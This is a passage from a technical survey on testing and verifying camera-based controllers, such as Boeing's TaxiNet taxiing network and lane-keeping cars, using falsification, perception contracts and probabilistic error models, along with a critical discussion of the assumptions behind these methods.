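Both studies simulate forwards from a starting state. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, worked backwards from the edge of the runway. They divided 150 m of runway into a grid of about a million states, recorded TaxiNet's steering command for the X-Plane picture at each one, and computed which states eventually lead off the runway. One patch of these states led them to a painted side marking that the network mistook for the centreline. The aircraft taxied correctly when they covered the marking in the pictures, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

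The backward computation took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. This comparison slightly overstates the method's speed advantage, because random runs hit the marking failure once in 145 attempts on average, which takes about 15 minutes at six seconds a run. The method's main advantage is that it maps all the bad states, but each map covers one stretch of runway at one time of day, and its accuracy depends on the grid.

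*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) omits the images and allows any error in the state estimates within a set range. When that range covers 99.7 per cent of the network's errors, the taxi controller is unsafe even from a start on the centreline. This result might depend on a sequence of errors that no real images produce, so it is a possible failure that needs testing.

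*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sequences of observation errors that make a simulated car crash. It measures what share of the sequences end in a crash, how well they match the common kinds of crash, and how much of the full variety of crashes they cover. A generator that always produced the same crash would have a perfect crash rate but poor coverage.

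*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) combines a verifier with driving tests to check camera-only steering on two simulated roads. It takes two pictures from the same spot, for example in clear weather and in fog, and verifies the steering network on every blend of the two. The verifier's predictions matched every outcome on the highway, and it also flagged possible failures that nobody had yet tested in the closed loop. But a pixel-by-pixel blend is only a rough model of thinner fog.

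Sorting failures is also becoming automatic. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups the collisions of a camera-guided indoor robot by their image sequences. The groups include collisions involving thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged gaps. Several match causes that researchers had found by hand.

### Choosing the conditions, the score and the sampler

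A search over too narrow a range of conditions can miss failures. Julian and colleagues drew their 400 random runs from between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so they could not have found an early-morning weakness like that of Boeing's network. If the range is too wide, the search also finds failures that have nothing to do with perception. In the simplified taxi model, an aircraft that starts 8 m out and points 30 degrees away from the line is still 3.2 m off after ten seconds, even with perfect estimates. Fremont and colleagues chose their ranges so that the aircraft could always get back in time, and confirmed this by replaying the failures with the true state.

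When a controller uses a camera, the tester also has to decide what to vary. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that many tools pick the sensor readings freely, which makes no sense for images that depend on where the vehicle has gone. They instead vary the surroundings and let the simulator produce the images. Their method changes one detail of a scene at a time and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects.

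A search for failures needs a score that defines which outcomes count as bad. *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026) reports that 0.45 per cent of 2,000 simulated drone dockings failed, some only because the drone ran out of time after a safety check had correctly paused its descent. A search that scored every failed docking as bad would collect these harmless delays along with dangerous approaches.

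Samplers that concentrate on bad scores find rare failures sooner but test little else. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs, shifts the probabilities towards the worst ones and repeats. When Fremont and colleagues applied it to a retrained TaxiNet for about 1,200 runs, 95 per cent of the runs started between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, around the crossing, and nearly all the rest started in the first 200 m. This located the worst places but left most of the runway almost untested. Moss warns that the method can also settle on a local minimum, where every small change improves the score although worse failures exist elsewhere. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which applies adaptive stress testing to a commercial driving planner, notes that the learning algorithm may affect which failures appear. If a second sampler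 finds a kind of failure that the first missed, the search is still incomplete.

### A search that finds no failure

A search without failures proves that the simulated runs met the requirement. It proves nothing about any other run, however similar.

If a tester draws N runs independently from a fixed distribution and sees no failures, the probability of failure is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For the 400 runs of the small network, this puts the chance of being off the runway after 20 seconds below 0.75 per cent. Getting below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, or almost three years of simulated taxiing at 30 seconds each.

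The bound holds only for that distribution in that simulator. The 400 runs included none of the pixel changes that adaptive stress testing later used, so they provide no evidence about those changes. A guided search does not give this bound, because it chooses each set of conditions based on earlier results.

Small numbers of clean runs are especially weak evidence. A tester who stopped after 100 random runs would have missed the runway-marking failure half the time. *FalconWing* (2025) reports that a small camera-guided aircraft landed successfully in all ten simulated attempts, which rules out only failure rates above 26 per cent. The real aircraft then failed two of ten landings, both after a steep nose-down start and with flicker in the video.

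## Replacing camera and network with a contract on their errors

When a search finds no failures, the next step is to attempt a proof, which needs a limit on the network's estimates. A perception contract sets this limit by giving, for each true state, the set of estimates the network may output. The contract doesn't involve images, so the safety proof can use these sets in place of the camera and the network.

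### Conformance and correctness

Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and network together produce at state x in surroundings e. Let E be the operating conditions, X₀ the starting states and R the states that the requirement allows. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M from states to sets of estimates that meets two conditions over some region X of states:

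1. Conformance: for every x in X and every e in E, the estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: if the loop starts in X₀ and the estimate at each step may be any member of M(x), the state never leaves R.

The error limits of 1 m and 5 degrees from the taxi example form such a contract. If the errors stay within these limits, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and parallel to it stays within about 4 m of the line, so the contract is correct for the 8 m requirement. This does not show that TaxiNet conforms to the contract.

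A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder to prove. If M(x) contains every conceivable estimate, conformance is certain but nothing about safety follows. Restricting M(x) to the true state reduces correctness to the old proof with perfect estimates, but no real network conforms.

Together the conditions imply safety, by induction. Let Reach(t) be the set of states that the loop with M can be in at step t. The real system starts in X₀, which is Reach(0). If its state x at step t is in Reach(t), then by conformance the network's estimate lies in M(x). The loop with M could therefore move from x to the same next state, so that state is in Reach(t + 1). Thus the real system's state is in Reach(t) at every step t, and by correctness all of these sets lie in R.

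Ordinary verification tools can check correctness because it involves only the dynamics, the controller and M, all of which have exact descriptions. The proof also makes no assumption about the order of the errors, so it still holds if a shadow corrupts six straight seconds of estimates, as long as each estimate stays in its set.

### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Take a system whose state is a single number x, which the controller tries to bring to zero. At each step the controller subtracts half of the estimate y:

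x⁺ = x − 0.5y

where x⁺ is the next state. Suppose that the tests cover states up to 2 on either side of zero, and that the estimate is always within r(x) = 0.2 + 0.3|x| of the truth there. Then

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5r(x) = 0.65|x| + 0.1

A system that starts at 2 is within 1.4 of zero after one step, within 1.01 after two and within 0.49 after five. The bound keeps falling towards 0.1/0.35, so the state settles within 0.29. (The condition that Dean and colleagues use for linear systems gives the same figure, 0.2/(1 − 0.3).)

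The largest error in the tested range is 0.8, at |x| = 2. A uniform contract with r = 0.8 covers the same errors, but it gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.4, which proves only that the state settles within 0.8 of zero. If the requirement is to end up within 0.5 of zero and stay there, only the state-dependent contract proves it for the same network. The uniform contract fails because it allows errors near zero that the network makes only far from zero.

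An engineer could make the uniform bound work by remeasuring the errors within 0.8 of zero, where they reach only 0.44, and repeating the proof. But the contract would then have a different bound in each of two regions, which would already make it state-dependent. Mitra and colleagues note that uniform bounds work when the surroundings hardly change and become too restrictive as the surroundings vary more.

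### The charge of circularity

As Li and colleagues state the theorem, the region X must contain every state that the real system reaches. This looks circular, because where the system goes is what has to be proved. They answer that X can be a very crude guess, from which the contract can then prove a much tighter bound. In the example, X is everything within 2 of zero, and the bound it proves is 0.29.

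The induction above also shows that the state stays within 2, because it uses conformance only at states in the sets Reach(t). Those sets belong to the loop with M, so a tool can compute them, or an over-approximation of them, without the network. X only has to contain the computed sets. In the example, the loop with M takes every state within 2 to a state within 1.4, so the proof never relies on an error estimate from outside the tested range. If the errors grew as 0.2 + 1.2|x| instead, the loop with M could go from 2 to 2.3, which is outside that range, and the proof would fail. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* avoids this problem because its definition requires conformance throughout the invariant set.

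### Contracts for a lane-keeping car

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, take the centre of each set from data and its size from the requirement. Their method has five steps:

1. Prove the loop safe with perfect estimates, and note the invariant that the proof relies on.
2. Divide the states into cells.
3. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's estimate from the true values. The prediction is the centre of M(x), so a steady bias in the network moves the set instead of enlarging it.
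4. Let an optimisation program search the whole cell for the estimate closest to the centre that would break the invariant, and set the radius just below that distance.
5. Count how many test estimates fall inside the resulting sets.

A contract made this way is correct by construction. Conformance is whatever the count in step 5 turns out to be.

The hand-sized loop illustrates step 4. The next state stays within 0.5 exactly when y lies between 2x − 1 and 2x + 1, so the largest safe radius around the true value is 1 − |x|. The network may therefore be wrong by up to 1 at the centre but only by up to 0.5 at the edge. A cell from x = 0.4 to x = 0.5 has to use its smallest safe radius, 0.5, even though 0.6 would be safe at x = 0.4. Narrower cells therefore give larger sets, which can contain more estimates.

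Hsieh and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated electric car in a lane 4 m wide. The car's perception uses LaneNet, a network that identifies the pixels belonging to lane markings. Further code fits curves to these pixels and computes the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre. The states ranged up to 1.2 m from the centre and 15 degrees off the lane's direction, and were divided into 40, 80 or 160 cells. The pictures showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and each cell had at least 300 test pictures. Computing a contract took between 7 and 10 seconds per cell.

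In several of the 160 cells, more than 90 per cent of the test estimates conformed. Results improved with finer cells and when the test pictures showed only two-lane roads. Conformance was poor in two groups of cells. In one, the car is far to one side and points further outwards, which is dangerous. The other group lies around the middle of the lane, where the car is safest.

The invariant explains the second group. Hsieh and colleagues first required that V = √(d² + ψ²) never increase, where d is the distance from the lane centre and ψ is the heading error. The matching requirement in the hand-sized loop is |x⁺| ≤ |x|. It allows an error of at most |x|, which is zero at the centre, so no network with any error there can meet it. The network with r(x) = 0.2 + 0.3|x| meets it only beyond |x| = 0.29. When they instead required that V stay below 1.27, the bad cells in the middle disappeared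 and those at the dangerous corners remained. A low score can therefore result from the choice of invariant, so one has to look at where the low scores are before attributing them to the network.

Code can differ from the formula it implements, so they also joined the contract to the controller's C code and ran CBMC, a program that searches code for violations of a stated property. They then ran 50 three-second simulations in which random estimates from the coarsest contract replaced the network, and the car's average tracking error was close to that of the real system. In a second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, conformance was again poor near the centre and in the dangerous corners.

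### Contracts as decision trees

The estimates that preserve an invariant can form a much more awkward shape than a ball around a centre. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) write contracts as decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. Each rule compares a sum or difference of true and estimated values with a limit. For example, one rule requires the sum of the true heading and the estimated heading error to be less than 0.132.

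Two programs, a learner and a teacher, build the tree. The learner starts with pairs of true values and network estimates that are known to preserve the invariant, and proposes a tree that accepts all of them. The teacher, an optimisation program, searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. The learner adds any such pair to its data as a forbidden example and builds a new tree. This repeats until the teacher finds no such pair, and the last tree becomes the contract.

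Astorga and colleagues used the same car and farm robot, and dealt with the trouble at the lane centre by relaxing the invariant. V may now rise, but only while it stays below a threshold ρ:

V(next state) ≤ max(V(state), ρ)

The car starts within 1.2 m and 15 degrees, where V is at most 1.23. With ρ = 1, it therefore always stays within 1.23 m of the centre, inside the lane edge at 2 m. In the hand-sized loop, ρ = 0.29 is enough. Some experiments also let the car's speed take any value from 2.5 to 3 m/s, so the contract had to be safe at every speed in that range.

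Astorga and colleagues report that the contracts generalised well to pictures from closed-loop runs. However, the teacher sometimes returned false counterexamples because of rounding and approximate trigonometry. When it could find no genuine counterexample, they accepted the contract as safe, which they acknowledge is not strictly a proof. Some of the training pictures also showed failures. When the car was at the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove off the road. For such regions they fitted the contract only to the safe pictures. The resulting contract describes good estimates, but it can't show that the car is safe there, since the network is known to violate it.

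### Shrinking the operating conditions

A network that breaks its contract in fog may still respect it on a clear day. Both lane-keeping studies fixed the range of conditions in advance. Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm, DaRePC, that adjusts the range until the proof succeeds or a counterexample turns up:

1. Sample states and conditions from the full range, run the real perception code on each, and fit a contract. One regression gives the centre of M(x). A second gives the radius, at a size that takes in a chosen share of the samples.
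2. Take a set of starting states and compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, with the contract in place of perception.
3. If the whole of this set lies outside R at some moment, stop and report the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
4. If only part of it lies outside R, split the starting states in two, discard the conditions under which the estimates were furthest from the truth, fit a new contract and go back to step 2. One nominal condition, in which the system is known to work from at least one start, always stays in.
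5. When every set of starting states has passed, report the contract and the conditions that are left.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops with one of the two answers, provided that the contract conforms and narrows to the network's actual estimates as the conditions shrink to the nominal one. The system must also meet or violate the requirement with some margin, because a run that exactly touched the boundary could keep the algorithm splitting forever.

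Once a set of starting states passes, the procedure does not recheck it when a later round changes the contract. The final answer is therefore sound only if each new contract fits inside the previous one. In the landing data, the contracts after zero, three and six rounds were nested, but the regressions do not guarantee this.

### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

The first case study is a simulated automatic landing. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. This is the actual perception code, which is far too large for a network verifier. R is a series of boxes around the glide path that shrink towards the runway, and an aircraft that leaves them must abort the landing.

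In the second study, a small drone flies through a row of gates in a laboratory. The simulator is a learned model that renders realistic images of the room from any position. A particle filter estimates the drone's position by keeping many guesses, moving them according to the drone's dynamics and retaining those that match the camera images.

| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
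| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of shrinking | 12 | 23 |
| Share of samples inside the contract | 92.4% (target 90%) | 72.4% (target 70%) |
| Simulated runs within the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 met the requirement | 20 of 20 met it |
| Share of estimates inside the contract in those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulated runs in the discarded conditions | 8 of 10 broke the requirement | 19 of 20 broke it |

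DaRePC may discard conditions that are safe but hard to prove safe, but the simulations in the last row suggest that it did not discard many.

For the landing, ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the sun's angle from the runway ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (−6 to 34 degrees). The nominal condition was ambient light of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. DaRePC discarded many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also discarded a patch close to the nominal brightness, with ambient light of 0.95 to 1.1 and a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), where glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, perception worked reliably in ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the low ambient light.

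A simple rule such as "land only in good light" would therefore have allowed landings in glare and forbidden some safe ones. To use the map that DaRePC produces, though, a pilot has to know the current sun angle and ambient light. The sun's angle can be calculated from the time, the place and the runway's direction, but ambient light is harder to measure on the simulator's scale during a real approach.

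Li and colleagues then widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample, after splitting the set of starting states five times and shrinking the set of conditions eight times. All 30 simulated approaches from the reported starts and conditions violated the requirement.

These contracts establish that the state stays in a given region. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the idea to stability. They require a Lyapunov function that proves convergence whichever estimate in M(x) the network outputs, so that the system both avoids danger and approaches its target. They, too, use the contracts to find workable conditions for automatic landing, with both rendered images and images from Google Earth.

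### Starting from the requirement

All these methods need a network to collect data from. One can also derive the requirements on perception from the rest of the system alone. In the hand-sized loop, the estimate must lie between 2x − 1 and 2x + 1, whatever network produces it.

The taxi loop gives a similar rule. Let B be a limit on the crosstrack estimate's error, in metres, and C a limit on the heading estimate's error, in degrees. With one steering command a second, an aircraft that starts on the line and parallel to it stays within about 1.02(B + 0.595C) metres of it in the simplified model. To meet Boeing's strict 1.5 m requirement, B + 0.595C must not exceed 1.47. Limits of 0.5 m and 1.6 degrees satisfy this. If B is 1 m, C has to be below 0.8 degrees.

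Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this kind of derivation for TaxiNet in a second 2023 paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. According to a survey by Mitra and colleagues, the method models the aircraft and its controller as a finite set of states with transitions between them. It replaces the camera and network with a worst-case perception component that may report any estimate in any state. An algorithm then computes the weakest assumption about perception that makes the whole system safe. "Weakest" means that the assumption allows the output sequences of every network that would keep the aircraft safe.

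From this assumption the method extracts local rules that relate the true state to the estimate, much as a contract does, and developers can test or train a network against them. If even generous rules can't be found, the controller probably needs work, and the developers learn this before they have trained anything. Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a version that mentions only estimates, since the true state is not available in flight. (The alternative is to run a contract backwards, from an estimate to the states that could have produced it.)

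Starting from the requirement gives a result that holds for any network. After retraining, only conformance needs another check, whereas a contract fitted to the old network's errors may need replacing. But an assumption derived without the network can't reveal how that network fails, such as the perception failure in glare that DaRePC found.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does the same sort of subtraction for systems made of many parts. Here a contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. The user supplies contracts for the whole system and for the parts that exist, and the tool computes a contract for the missing part. This operation is called the quotient.

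In one example, two parts are connected in series. For an input i of at most 1, the whole system must output at most 2i + 1. The first part guarantees an output m of at most 2i. Pacti computes that the missing second part must output at most m + 1 whenever m is at most 2. Together, the two parts then output at most 2i + 1, as required. The exact quotient is the loosest specification that works, but it is often long and includes signals that the missing part never receives. Pacti therefore returns a version that may be stricter but uses only the missing part's inputs and outputs.

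They apply this to a car at a pedestrian crossing. The missing part is the object detector, and q is the share of pedestrians that it recognises. The controller's contract says that if q is at least 0.6, the car behaves correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 1.58q − 0.622. The requirement for the whole car, at distance d from the crossing, is a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), for d between 1 and 10. Solving for q gives

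q ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and never less than 0.6

The detector has to recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians at d = 1 and 70 per cent at d = 5, and from d = 6.7 onwards only the 60 per cent minimum applies. These numbers are not suitable as a safety target, because the requirement is for correct behaviour in only 89 per cent of cases at d = 1 and in none at d = 10. The controller's line also comes from calculations at a selection of detection rates. The example shows how to turn a requirement on the car into one on the detector that the team building the detector can test.

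### Conformance rests on samples

Conformance, the first of the two conditions, is the weak point of every method here except the pure derivations, which face the same problem once someone chooses a network. It must hold for every picture the camera could take at a given state, and nobody can define that set for a network verifier. Faster verifiers would not help because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, a contract relates the estimate to the true value behind the picture, which is not an input to the network.

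Developers use samples to check whether the camera and network meet the contract. They mostly get the true state from simulators, though real trials with precise positioning equipment can also supply it at a higher cost. The number of samples limits how far the measured share of images that meet the contract can be from the true share, but only for images from the same distribution as the samples.

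The share of estimates that fall within the contract depends on the distribution they come from. The drone contract contained 72.4 per cent of the estimates in the fitting data and 93.6 per cent of those in the simulated flights. The share rose here, but a change of weather or airport could just as well lower it. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution stays the same in service. Their landing study describes the surroundings by two numbers, ambient light and sun angle, so the contract does not cover worn markings or a wet runway. They mention a similar analysis of fog and rain but give no results from it.

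A contract is harder to apply to the drone because its particle filter also uses earlier images. The filter's estimate therefore depends on the route as well as on the current state and conditions, which the definition of a contract doesn't allow for. Li and colleagues addressed this by sampling along the planned route, which should be adequate as long as the drone stays near it.

The most serious gap is that the theorem requires every estimate to conform, but in the 30 simulated landings about 410 of 30,000 estimates did not, or roughly 14 per landing. All 30 landings still succeeded, though one left the computed reachable set. The proof evidently had enough margin to cover these violations, but it doesn't establish how many more it could cover. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of conforming estimates as a probability that the system is safe.

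The small example loop shows why it is not enough to know how often the network meets the contract. Suppose the state has settled at 0.29 and the network then makes an error of 0.6, about twice what the contract allows. The state moves to 0.44, still within the required 0.5, and the next good estimates bring it back. If the network makes the same error twice in a row, the state reaches 0.52 and exceeds the limit. A single error of 2 would take it to 1.14 in one step. All three cases could occur with a network that meets the contract 98.6 per cent of the time, and successive images from a moving camera tend to produce the same error.

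## Replacing camera and network with measured error probabilities

A probabilistic abstraction is a table that gives, for each true state, the probability of each estimate. The table replaces the camera and the network, and a program then computes how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. A perception contract can't give the probability of an accident because it doesn't record how often each estimate occurs.

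Păsăreanu and colleagues built a table of measured error probabilities for Boeing's TaxiNet. The table's size depends only on the number of possible estimates, so a larger network would not make the analysis harder.

### From images to probabilities

The controller in the model can only go straight, turn left or turn right, so it needs only a rough version of the state. The model divides crosstrack error into five bins: centre (within 1.6 m of the line), near left and near right (1.6 to 4.8 m), and far left and far right (4.8 to 8 m). Heading has three bins: straight (up to about 11.7 degrees either way), and left and right (from there to 35 degrees).

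They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often each true bin led to each estimated bin. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing a count by its row total gives a probability. TaxiNet reports "left" for a straight heading with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304.

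The crosstrack matrix has five columns, but the controller reacts only to the side on which the network places the aircraft, so three are enough here:

| True position | Estimated left | Estimated centre | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Near left | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Centre | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| Near right | 0.1% | 34% | 66% |
| Far right | 0% | 24% | 76% |

TaxiNet chooses the correct crosstrack bin for 62.4 per cent of the images and the correct heading bin for 70.0 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that it does best on the centreline, probably because most of its training runs followed the line. They also say that it makes no blatant errors, such as placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the line. This is nearly true for position, with 8 such errors in about 7,000 off-centre images, but not for heading, where TaxiNet reports "left" for 211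 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right. These 211 errors cause nearly all of the early heading failures.

### The aircraft as a Markov chain

The controller follows a fixed table:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
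| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft model is equally simple. If the aircraft is pointing straight, a turn changes its heading by one bin and moves it one bin sideways. If it is pointing to one side, a turn the other way straightens it, and going straight carries it one bin further in the direction it points. The aircraft fails if it turns further in the direction it already points, which takes its heading past 35 degrees, or if it moves outwards from a far bin, which takes it off the taxiway.

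Combining this model with the two probability tables gives a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability that the chain reaches a failure within a given number of moves.

### Two moves by hand

The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The controller turns right if the network reports "centre" and "left", or if it reports a position on the left together with a heading of "left" or "straight". The probability of this is

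0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266

The same kind of sum gives 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight. So in this model, an aircraft that needs no correction gets one nearly 40 per cent of the time, usually to the right.

After a right turn, the aircraft is in the near-right bin and points right. It now fails if the controller turns right again. For that, the network has to report "centre" (0.339) and "left" (0.107), or a position on the left (0.001) and a heading other than "right" (0.484):

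0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.037

The chance of a heading failure within two moves is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.98 per cent. Failures on the left add almost nothing to this, because TaxiNet classified left-pointing aircraft correctly 96 per cent of the time and never as right-pointing. The aircraft can't leave the taxiway in two moves, because it needs three to cross the bins.

### Longer runs and confidence intervals

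Continuing the same arithmetic gives these totals (the last row extrapolates from the first nine moves):

| Moves | Turned too far | Left the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 7.1% |
| 29 | about 25% | about 21% |

A run ends at its first failure, so the columns can be added. Nearly half of all runs fail within 29 moves, the longest horizon in the study. Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough, because a separate planning layer sets waypoints and the controller only steers from one to the next. But a taxi route has many waypoints, and after the first few moves the model loses a little over 2 per cent of the remaining aircraft at every move. (They also model a run-time guard that rejects suspect images, which lowers both failure probabilities.)

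These figures treat the measured frequencies as exact. To allow for sampling error, the group used FACT, a tool that leaves each transition probability as an unknown and derives a formula for the probability of failure in terms of those unknowns. FACT then uses the image counts to compute a range for each unknown, and finds the smallest and largest values the formula can take within those ranges. These two values are the ends of a confidence interval for the failure probability.

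The formula grows very quickly with the horizon. PRISM handled a horizon setting of N = 30 in under 0.1 seconds, while FACT could not go beyond N = 4 within two hours. In the published code, N = 4 allows only three moves. Even reaching N = 4 required leaving out every transition that had no examples in the data. For instance, none of the 398 far-left images led to an estimate on the right, but a true rate of up to 0.75 per cent would be consistent with that result. FACT could solve only one case both with and without the unseen transitions, a heading failure at N = 3, and including them made very little difference.

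The intervals are published as plots, with scales that end at 4 per cent for leaving the taxiway and 6 per cent for turning too far. Păsăreanu and colleagues' printed input for FACT swaps the counts of centred images read as left (40) and as right (604). This raises the three-move probabilities to 1.4 per cent for leaving the taxiway and 2.5 per cent for turning too far. If FACT ran on this input, its intervals for the unguarded system apply to a slightly different network.

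Sampling error is a fairly small problem, and the bins and the assumptions behind the table matter much more. With 1,972 images, the most important rate, 10.7 per cent, has a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 12 per cent. Across that interval, the two-move failure probability varies only from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent.

### What the coarse bins do

The bins make the model too pessimistic in some respects. An aircraft that points 12 degrees to the right and turns slightly further counts as having passed 35 degrees. In the model, three badly chosen moves take an aircraft on the centreline off the taxiway, which extends 8 m to either side.

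In other respects the bins make the model too optimistic. A heading of 11 degrees counts as straight, and in the model an aircraft that points straight and doesn't turn stays in its bin forever. At the taxiing speed of 5 m/s, a real aircraft with that heading would drift sideways at almost 1 m/s and pass the 8 m limit in less than nine seconds.

The bins distort the measured accuracy too. An estimate of 1.7 m for a true value of 1.5 m counts as an error, while an estimate of −1.5 m for the same true value counts as correct. TaxiNet's average errors are 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees, which are large compared with bins about 3 m and 23 degrees wide, so many of the counted errors are probably estimates that fall just across a bin boundary from the true value.

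The failure probabilities are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on the real ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as average-case and plan to use finer bins. They report that Boeing cared more about the trends than the exact numbers and began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

### Four assumptions behind the table

The distribution of images has to stay fixed, because the probabilities average over the light, weather and places shown in the 11,108 images. Fremont and colleagues found differences between times of day and parts of the runway, so this average may not describe any single hour, let alone another airport.

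The images also have to be independent samples, and consecutive pictures from one run are not independent. If the images came in groups of ten near-duplicates, the 1,972 right-pointing ones would carry about as much information as 197, and the interval around 10.7 per cent would widen from 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points on each side.

The model treats crosstrack and heading errors as independent, but a shadow across the centreline could easily cause both. In the two-move calculation, a heading failure requires a wrong position and a wrong heading from the same image, and the model multiplies their probabilities, 0.339 and 0.107. The probability of a heading failure within two moves would be close to zero if the two errors never occurred together, and 2.9 per cent if they coincided as often as the table permits. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a single matrix for both variables would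 be more precise. However, it would have 15 rows, some with few images.

The hardest assumption to defend is that errors are independent from step to step. The chain draws each estimate without regard to the last one, but real perception errors tend to persist. Suppose glare makes TaxiNet report "centre" and "left" whatever the aircraft does. The controller turns right, receives the same report and turns right again, and the aircraft fails. Failure is certain under this glare, but the chain gives the sequence a probability of 0.9 per cent because it treats the second misreading as independent of the first.

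With both tables unchanged, persistence can raise the two-move figure from 1 per cent to 3.7 per cent. This happens if all the images that cause a second right turn come from the same light that caused the first. Two networks with identical confusion matrices can therefore differ almost fourfold after two moves, and PRISM would return 1 per cent for both. If every misreading behind a first right turn lasted for one more move, the figure would rise to 27 per cent, but that would contradict the heading table, because TaxiNet would have to misread right-pointing aircraft much more often than it did.

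Over a long run, persistence might even lower the figure, because the errors would be concentrated in a few badly lit runs. The confusion matrices don't record the order of the images, so they can't show whether this happens. Mitra and colleagues list probabilistic models that account for this order among the open problems.

### Choosing the controller from the same table

Once the error probabilities are known, they can also guide the design of the controller. The TaxiNet study builds on DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) that uses them for this purpose. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, DeepDECS uses the same kind of probabilistic abstraction as the TaxiNet study but searches for a controller with a safety guarantee instead of checking a given one. It does not compute confidence intervals.

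The taxi model shows why searching for a controller is better than adjusting one by hand. TaxiNet reports "left" for 30 per cent of straight headings, so an engineer might tell the controller to go straight instead of turning right when the estimated position is "centre" and the estimated heading is "left". Within three moves, this almost eliminates heading failures, but an aircraft that has strayed to the left now often fails to turn back, and the chance of leaving the taxiway rises from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent. The total chance of failure rises slightly, from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent. With three actions for each of nine kinds of estimate, there are 19,683 possible controllers, and changing the action for one estimate alters how often the aircraft encounters all the others.

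### Object detectors and distance

A single confusion matrix is too crude for a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle, because detectors miss distant objects more often than near ones. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) therefore use confusion matrices that depend on distance. They also use matrices that group objects by facts relevant to the safety requirement instead of by the detector's own classes. Mitra and colleagues report that Badithela's team applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian and analysed the resulting chain with Storm, another probabilistic model checker.

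Splitting the data by distance leaves two sources of error. Each frequency comes from a limited number of images, and the true detection rate still changes within each distance bin. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with both by replacing each probability with an interval:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. In each bin, compute a confidence interval for the average detection rate. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole model with 40 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − 0.05/40, or 99.875 per cent.
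3. Fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to detection against distance. Widen each interval at both ends by the amount that the curve changes within the bin.

The model checker then uses the worst-case probability in each interval. When rounding into bins leaves more than one possible next state, it also uses the worst of them, which the TaxiNet model doesn't do.

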